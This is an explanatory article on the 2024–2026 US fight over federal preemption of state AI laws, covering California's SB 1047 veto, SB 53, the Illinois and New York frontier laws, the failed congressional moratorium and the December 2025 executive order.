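# The US fight over preempting state AI laws, 2024 to 2026

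## What preemption means, and the 2024 veto of California's SB 1047

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Since 2024, Congress, the White House, the states and the AI industry have fought over whether to preempt state laws on artificial intelligence. Supporters argue that a patchwork of differing state laws will slow down a national industry. Opponents reply that states should be free to experiment because the technology is changing so fast, and that states already regulate many of the places where people use AI, such as schools and police departments.

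Forty-one states passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024, according to a New York University count cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Most of those laws are narrow. For instance, twenty-two states banned using AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. The fight over preemption is mainly about two other groups of laws: safety rules for the companies that train the most capable models, and broader rules for businesses whose AI systems help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, also strongly influenced the fight.

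### How federal law overrides state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), describes how courts have applied it. Preemption is express when a federal statute contains a clause specifying which state laws it displaces. In 1978, for example, Congress barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes or services. Preemption is implied when judges infer from a federal law's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law. They may find that federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot regulate the field at all, as with nuclear safety. They may also find that a state law conflicts with federal law, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to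 achieve.

Courts therefore look beyond the wording of a preemption clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules blocked certain claims under state law, although the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. In the states' favor, judges presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless it makes that clear. But the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it still applies to express preemption clauses. Some commentators already expect implied preemption of state AI laws. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, expects that a Senate bill on voluntary best practices would let federal agencies occupy the entire field. That seems doubtful, since voluntary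 practices fall far short of pervasive regulation.

Congress can also choose how much room to leave states. A federal rule can be a floor, which allows stricter state laws, or a ceiling, which states may not exceed. The national rules on nutrition labels worked as a ceiling that states could enforce but not change. When Congress overrode state limits on vehicle pollution in 1967, it made a single exception, allowing California to seek a waiver. A savings clause lists whole categories of state law that a preemption clause leaves untouched. Bullock (2025) observes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that Republican proposals to preempt state AI laws have typically made some such exception for child safety.

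A moratorium bans state AI laws for a fixed period, with or without federal rules to replace them. Fu and Phillips-Robins find, however, that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it displaced with a federal rule. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. A moratorium without such a scheme is therefore open to a legal challenge that a federal standard would avoid.

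A president has even less power. An executive order announces policy and directs federal officials, but it is not a statute, and Bullock points out that President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws neither voided nor purported to void any of them. The Justice Department can sue a state, but according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, it must base its case on a federal statute or the Constitution because the order gives it no new legal power. Unlike executive orders, federal regulations can override state law, as Sehgal (2026) notes in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, a set of slides for the Vermont legislature, but an agency can issue them only with authority from Congress.

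### Two kinds of state AI law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning toward that total and imposes its heaviest duties only on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

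A large developer in California must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The company must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, report to the state on risks from models it uses internally, and give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold need only publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. They also may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. Only large developers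 face the act's civil penalties.

New York and Illinois followed the same design with some changes, which the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
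| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat violation |

The audit is the largest addition, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* highlights that neither earlier law requires one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement and share the cost of administering the law.

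These laws are not much of a patchwork, because a developer can satisfy all three by meeting the strictest term on each point. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls them substantially harmonized and concludes that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard, since developers will offer the same models everywhere. But this supports another complaint about state AI laws: if the strictest state sets the terms for the country, legislators in Illinois are deciding how companies in California audit their models.

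Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the main example of the broader kind. As first passed, it covered both developers and deployers, the businesses that use an AI system, often one built by someone else. A company falls under the act if its system is used in "consequential" decisions, including those on housing, employment, health care and education, regardless of how much computation went into training the system. A startup that sells software for screening job applicants could therefore be covered by the Colorado act but not by SB 53. The act required extensive documentation, assessments of the risk of discrimination, and reasonable care to protect consumers from it. Fu and Phillips-Robins consider this a significant expansion of regulation. Courts usually hold an employer or landlord liable after discrimination has happened, whereas Colorado placed duties on software developers before anyone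 had used their systems.

Few states followed Colorado. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas legislators reduced theirs to a much lighter law. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had reservations about the act he signed, and the state's legislators delayed it, then rewrote it in 2026 after a lawsuit.

Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for a federal rule is strongest for model development, where a few companies sell much the same product nationwide after very large up-front costs. They think it is weaker for uses such as mortgage decisions, where states have long experience and local conditions differ. In September 2025 they saw no state about to set national policy on its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the frontier laws suggests that this has since changed for model development, though the change came from three states copying one another, not from the single outlier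 state that preemption's supporters had warned about.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The outlier they usually had in mind was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered any company that fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A state agency could have changed the computation thresholds from 2027, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

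Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a detailed safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down promptly. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, not to copies that others had downloaded and were running themselves. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required yearly outside audits starting in 2026 and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check the identity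 of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

The bill would have let the state attorney general sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just above the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

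The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Much of Silicon Valley opposed it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and the Chamber of Commerce was among the organizations urging a veto, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, supported the bill. In their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide and promised to keep working on legislation.

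Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or more so. Newsom also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Finally, Newsom wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

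The objections about size and use are reasonable. But a law that sorts AI systems by the setting and the stakes of the decision looks a lot like Colorado's, which advocates of preemption would soon cite as an example of overreach. The objection about size is a better argument for adding rules for small models than for dropping the bill's rules for large ones, because the danger from small models doesn't make large ones any safer.

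Newsom's veto message gives little support for reading the veto as an early vote for federal preemption. He did not mention preemption, and he explicitly disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", "especially absent federal action by Congress", provided that it rested on evidence. He also pointed to more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. He did not need a veto to give Congress the last word, because section 22609 of SB 1047 already made the bill inapplicable wherever federal law preempted it.

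The reading has some support, because Newsom seems to have preferred a federal rule, if there was to be one. His veto message refers with approval to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was developing. But a governor can want Congress to act without wanting it to stop the states, and other governors have taken that position. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation and had so far been unwilling to, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

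### How SB 53 answered the veto

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Senate had approved the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

The new law met the demand for evidence most directly. An expert working group had reported to the governor on frontier AI before it passed, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of SB 53 to that report. The legislators also dropped most of what had made SB 1047 forceful, including the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the duties on computing clusters and the attorney general's power to seek damages under the act. An Assembly committee considered a draft that still required audits, starting in 2030, but the final text does not. The maximum penalty fell to $1 million per violation.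 SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their own limits on acceptable risk, where SB 1047 would have set the limit by law, and it penalizes large developers that depart from what they publish.

Legislators changed little in response to the veto message's first objection, which concerned model size. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. It drops the $100 million test for training cost and adds the $500 million revenue test, which ties the heaviest duties even more closely to company size. None of its duties depends on whether a model makes critical decisions or is used in a high-risk setting. In its findings, the legislature did accept Newsom's point that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it acknowledged that new legislation may then be necessary. It also ordered a yearly review of the definitions. Newsom signed the bill anyway, most likely because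 a crude threshold matters less when crossing it brings paperwork instead of a possible bar on release and a penalty of $10 million or more.

SB 53 also leaves more room for federal rules than SB 1047 did. Both bills yield wherever federal law preempts them, but SB 53 also lets the state designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, which developers may then follow instead. Illinois allows something similar for its whole act, provided the federal rules require comparable audits. Both states leave much less room for their own cities and counties. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Both legislatures accepted that frontier developers should not have to answer to every local government,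 but saw no reason to wait for Congress to write rules first.

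## The attempts in Congress to freeze state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. They proposed no federal rules to replace the state laws. The House passed the bill by one vote, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. House leaders tried to revive the idea in November through the annual defense bill and gave up in early December.

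### The case for a freeze

Supporters cited Congress's constitutional power over commerce between the states. "AI doesn't understand state borders," said Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, Fortune (2025) reported. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee and led the effort in the Senate, said he supported states' rights but considered AI an exception. "We need one clear federal standard," he said at a Politico summit, according to MeriTalk, arguing that contradictory rules from every state and city would guarantee failure.

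Cruz also presented the freeze as a matter of competition with China. He warned that any Republican who voted against it would be giving "a massive gift to communist China", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. As evidence he cited the early internet, recalling in remarks collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* that President Clinton chose light regulation while Europe required prior approval. He said the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. Cruz credited shale drilling as well as technology for that gap, so even by his account regulation explains only part of it. The comparison also doesn't address whether Congress or the states should regulate, since a single federal standard could be as strict as Europe's.

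House Republicans also pointed to an analysis that counted more than 1,000 AI bills in a year, most of them in the states, according to The Washington Times (2025). That figure overstates the burden on companies, since most bills fail and most of the AI laws that states passed in 2024 were narrow, but it does show how quickly the burden could grow. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing that it was "very difficult to imagine us figuring out how to comply" with 50 sets of rules.

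These arguments support a national standard, but supporters still had to explain why states should stop before Congress had written one. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, gave the best short answer when he said the moratorium "prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast" (Senate Commerce Committee, *ICYMI*). Early laws can be mistaken, and companies must spend money complying with them in the meantime. Colorado's AI Act was a good example. Governor Polis had signed it, but Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House committee that Polis supported the idea of a moratorium, though reportedly a shorter one (Privacy Daily, *House Commerce passes AI moratorium text despite mounting state opposition*, 2025). But Colorado's legislators later rewrote the act without a federal freeze.

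### The case against a freeze

Opponents' main objection was that the public would get nothing in return. If a state could not enforce its law on AI in hiring, for instance, no new federal rule would protect job applicants. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that this amounted to deciding "to prioritize innovation over everything else". Ten years also seemed very long to opponents. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that large language models did not exist ten years earlier. A freeze that began in 2015 would have covered their entire development.

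Opponents also argued that only the states were regulating AI. Cruz had helped write the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against sexual images published without consent, and boasted that it was "the only law in modern times regulating AI". This inadvertently supported the opponents' argument, because it implied that Congress had left all other AI regulation to the states. State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, called Congress "incapable of meaningful AI regulation" but said it was quite capable of stopping the states from acting.

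Both sides were therefore making a prediction about Congress. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said at a committee session that "we have to have a national standard" and hoped that Congress would find one. The Center for American Progress expects a freeze to make a national standard less likely, because conflicts among the states often push Congress to act. In the 1990s, for example, Congress passed Section 230, the law that limits websites' liability for what users post, after courts had reached conflicting decisions. The opponents have the stronger argument. A company that no longer has to worry about state laws has little reason to help pass a federal one, and the moratorium's only deadline for Congress was its own expiry.

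The third objection was about federalism. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government, and the Center for American Progress argues that the moratorium would have infringed on some of them. A state could not have enforced limits on how its own judges use AI to draft opinions, or a ban on deepfakes just before its own elections. Supporters pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* cites it as a precedent for a federal AI moratorium. But that law covered one well-defined kind of tax, while the moratorium would have covered almost any rule about a technology used in every part of the economy.

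### The House's ten-year ban

The House provision would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with AI, and barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the full text. States could still have passed AI laws, as a Senate Commerce Committee memo observed, but few would have done so if they could not enforce them.

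The definitions were broad. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that issued a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. That would include much ordinary credit-scoring software.

The exemptions were narrower than they looked. One covered laws that carry criminal penalties. The other covered laws that met three conditions: their main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI or streamline procedures for adopting it; they placed no substantive requirements on AI beyond those in federal law or in general laws that treated comparable systems alike; and any fees reflected costs. The drafters joined the conditions with "and", so this exemption, read literally, would have excluded an ordinary consumer-protection law, whose purpose is not to promote AI. States would have had to argue that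 such a law did not regulate AI at all.

Guthrie traced the language to Obernolte and other members of the House's AI task force. In committee, Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, called the ban a "giveaway to big tech" and proposed removing it, but lost 24 to 29. Republicans added the criminal-law exemption and the reference to interstate commerce before the bill reached the floor, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the package 215 to 214 on May 22. The package also covered taxes and spending, so the vote is weak evidence of how many members supported the moratorium.

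### How the Senate tied it to broadband money

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, so they planned to pass the package through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars reconciliation bills from including provisions that are not really about the budget. Obernolte argued that the moratorium qualified as "a necessary term and condition" of spending the $500 million, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). This argument was weak, because the department could buy software whatever the states did.

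Cruz therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. His committee's text of June 5 added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal broadband program, and required states to pause their AI rules to be eligible. Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025) explains that tying the pause to spending made the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on its rules, more likely to approve it, which she did. But the Commerce Department had already committed BEAD's money to the states, and Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reports that the text let the department take back grants from states that did not comply.

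Senators then spent much of June arguing over how much money was at stake. Cruz's office insisted that the pause, as the text now called it, would bind only states that chose to take some of the new $500 million. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, believed that it put the whole BEAD program at risk. Critics on the committee cited Utah, which had been allocated $317 million in BEAD funds. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in a legal memo that a court would most likely agree with Cantwell. On June 27 the parliamentarian ruled that the provision could stay only if its conditions applied to the new $500 million alone (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025).

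The ruling kept the moratorium in the bill but weakened the case for it. The new money came to about $10 million per state on average, and a state that valued its AI laws could turn it down. California would probably have done so, leaving companies subject to the rules that the moratorium's supporters most wanted to stop. A voluntary pause could not produce the single national standard that Cruz was asking for.

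### Why Republicans objected

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. The White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, as did the Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and conservative groups such as the Club for Growth.

But many Republicans wanted to protect AI laws in their own states. Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law in Texas, Cruz's home state. Senator John Cornyn, also of Texas, worried about how the moratorium would affect that law, and State Senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, called the provision "federal overreach". In Tennessee, Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to imitate an artist's voice and had the support of Nashville's music industry.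 She and Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were among the most determined Republican opponents.

State officials mostly made the federalism argument. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led a letter from a majority of Republican governors. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists 17 Republican governors among the opponents, along with 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. Child safety also mattered because it appealed to conservatives who had little interest in regulating industry. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of an AI chatbot over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity".

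### The five-year deal and the 99 to 1 vote

On the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the pause to five years and applied it only to states that took the new money. It also exempted "generally applicable" laws, and its examples included laws on child online safety, sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

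The exemption might not have covered laws written specifically for AI, such as one on companion chatbots for teenagers, because they are hard to describe as generally applicable. Even a general law was exempt only if it addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", a phrase that companies could have contested whenever a state tried to enforce such a law. The compromise also lacked the House's separate exemption for criminal laws. Cantwell further objected, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, that the commerce secretary could still pressure states into taking the new money because he had to approve their broadband plans.

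Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of June 30, calling its language "unacceptable", according to News From The States. She joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He withdrew the compromise and voted for removal himself when the Senate voted after 4 a.m. on July 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removal, according to the Associated Press report *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025).

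The margin overstates how far senators agreed, since they had little reason to vote for a provision that was certain to lose once Cruz had given up. Positions taken before the vote suggest a much closer split. Most of the 47 Democrats appeared ready to remove the moratorium, as did six Republicans: Blackburn; Hawley; Paul; Johnson; Susan Collins of Maine, who cosponsored the amendment; and Jerry Moran of Kansas, whom News From The States expected to oppose the moratorium. If all 47 Democrats and these six Republicans had voted to remove it and everyone else had backed Cruz, the result would have been 53 to 47.

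Not every opponent rejected preemption. Blackburn objected to Cruz's timing, arguing that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. The Center for American Progress, which also opposed the moratorium, attributes the measure's defeat to poor drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit it into a budget bill, and denies that almost all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws.

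### Cruz's SANDBOX Act

On September 10, Cruz proposed a broader plan and a bill to start it. In his opening statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Sen. Cruz*, he set out five aims for Congress: faster growth, free speech, an end to the patchwork of state rules, action against AI-enabled fraud, and the protection of human dignity. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), addressed the first aim. It would let companies ask for temporary relief from federal regulations that hinder an AI product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox.

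A company would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, naming each regulation it wanted waived or modified and explaining why the benefits outweighed the risks. The director would have 14 days to send the application to the agencies in charge of those regulations, and each agency would then have 90 days to decide, which could be extended once by 30 days. If an agency missed the deadline, the director would presume it had no objection. A company could appeal a refusal to the director, who could overrule the agency. The director could also propose waivers for other companies to use. These powers would shift some control over regulations from the agencies that know them best to an office whose job is to promote technology.

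Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to renew it unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement with the government. That agreement would set out how the company must reduce risks. The company would also have to tell the public about the waiver and report any consumer harm within 72 hours. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages. Each year the director would recommend regulations for Congress to repeal or amend, with a fast-track procedure for the votes.

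Under the sandbox bill, agencies could not punish a company for violating a waived regulation while it kept to its agreement, and even regulations that Congress had ordered agencies to write could be waived. Cruz therefore overstated the bill's safeguards when he promised that the sandbox was not "a free pass" and that conduct illegal without AI would stay illegal with it. The National Consumer Law Center's *Letter opposing S.2750* points out that the waivers could last ten years.

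The SANDBOX Act would not preempt any state law. It covers only federal agencies' rules and related guidance, so a frontier developer with a waiver would still have to follow California's SB 53. It would also require the director to share information with similar state programs and accept joint applications. Cruz put preemption under his third aim, which this bill did not advance. The two would have worked together, however, since preemption would remove state rules and the bill would let companies out of some of the federal rules that remained. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *SANDBOX Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

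### The defense bill

On November 17, Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana said that House leaders were considering adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Congress nearly always passes the NDAA, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump endorsed the plan the next day. He called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes and asked Congress to "put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). He warned that China would otherwise catch up and complained that some states wanted to build "Woke AI".

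The proposal did not match the request, since it would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal regulatory framework, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*. That left it open to the same objection Blackburn had raised in July. Republicans also needed Democratic votes this time, because a measure outside budget reconciliation required 60 votes in the Senate rather than a simple majority. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the provision "a poison pill".

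Republicans were divided too. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the idea "controversial" and said the White House was looking for a version that "preserves states' rights", Fox News reported. Cruz said the White House was "driving" the talks. In early December, House leaders left preemption out of the final defense bill. Scalise said only that the bill was not the "best place" for it and that Republicans would look for others. More likely, they lacked the votes. State officials, attorneys general and prominent Trump supporters still opposed the idea, and a fight over it could have delayed the defense bill. The White House returned to an executive order it had drafted in November.

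## The 2025 executive order and the 2026 proposals for a federal standard

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after House leaders dropped preemption from the defense bill. The order could not void any state law, so it told federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for ways to override their laws under existing statutes. It also asked Trump's advisers to draft legislation. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several versions of a national standard. Unlike the moratorium, the most detailed version would impose federal duties on AI companies in return for preemption.

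### The order's tools and what they produced

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the executive order as published in the Federal Register, gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The first argument is difficult because in 2023 the Supreme Court let California keep a law on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The second is also difficult, since there are few federal regulations on AI that a state law could conflict with.

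The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which the order criticizes as a law that might force models to produce false results. Neither suit led to a ruling, because on May 14, 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have hastened the change, but the act was already in trouble. Without a ruling, the Justice Department has no precedent to use against other states.

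The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include any law that requires AI models to alter truthful outputs or that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with laws on the list would lose their "non-deployment" funds from the federal broadband program BEAD, which are funds not needed for building networks. Once the list was published, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have 90 days to start considering a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. In late November, Broadband Breakfast listed the order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but not an FCC standard, as the year's main attempts to override state AI laws.

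The order also directed every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state whose AI law conflicted with the order's policy might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while receiving the money. This resembled the condition Cruz had put in the 2025 budget bill, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove. Congress had not approved the order's version either.

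The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, until March 11 to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The commissioners voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comment on a draft statement. According to the draft, a law like Colorado's act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

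That is true of any state law, so preemption depends on whether there is a conflict. Suppose a hiring model ranks applicants accurately but places one group lower, and a state makes the developer adjust the ranking. If the adjusted ranking is false, giving it to an employer could be deceptive, and the developer could not obey both laws. But a ranking is usually a prediction, which is hard to call true or false in advance. Colorado's original act required reasonable care to prevent discrimination but did not require any particular output. The state had replaced that act by July.

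The White House also pressured Utah directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House sent legislators a letter calling the bill "unfixable", and Fiefia withdrew it. He plans to bring it back in the coming session, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

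Other states went ahead with their own AI laws. Illinois enacted its frontier AI law in July, and Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI act although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

### Why these steps cannot preempt state law

Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, has responded to each federal move by arguing that only Congress can preempt state AI laws. Four days after the signing, he wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC made the same point about the FTC in its comments on the commission's draft statement.

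Butler is right about the order. EPIC's point about the FTC needs a qualification, because a properly authorized regulation can override state law. But the FTC has proposed only a policy statement explaining how it interprets its statute, and a judge is free to interpret the statute differently. If a judge agreed with the FTC, the statute itself would preempt the state law, and the policy statement would have served only as an argument for that interpretation. The FCC could in principle issue a regulation, but it would first have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models, not just communications.

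The order therefore put pressure on states through the risk of a lawsuit and the possible loss of grants, which each state had to weigh against the value of its AI law. This pressure may deter a legislature that is already unsure, but it cannot give companies a national standard, because each state can decide for itself whether to give in.

The order recognized that a national standard would need legislation. It directed two White House advisers to recommend a law that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave alone those on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on state governments' purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress, and nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

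### Trading preemption for federal duties

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework of recommendations that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, welcomed it but warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

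Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released a discussion draft meant to write the December order into law. She called for "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, and her office presented the bill as protecting children and creators, among others. The draft was largely consistent with her position in 2025, when she objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed protections of its own, because it would have blocked state laws and created federal protections at the same time. House Democrats responded to the push for preemption with the GUARDRAILS Act, which aims to keep states free to pass AI safeguards.

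The third position, between freezing state laws and leaving them alone, is that Congress should override state laws only where it replaces them with federal duties. One good argument for this is that a frontier model reaches every state on the day of its release, and a federal agency can use classified information and stop a dangerous release nationwide. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. There is also a political argument, since Republicans and much of the industry want preemption, many Democrats want safety rules, and neither side has had the votes to pass what it wants on its own. Jung concludes that preempting state AI laws will require bipartisan compromise.

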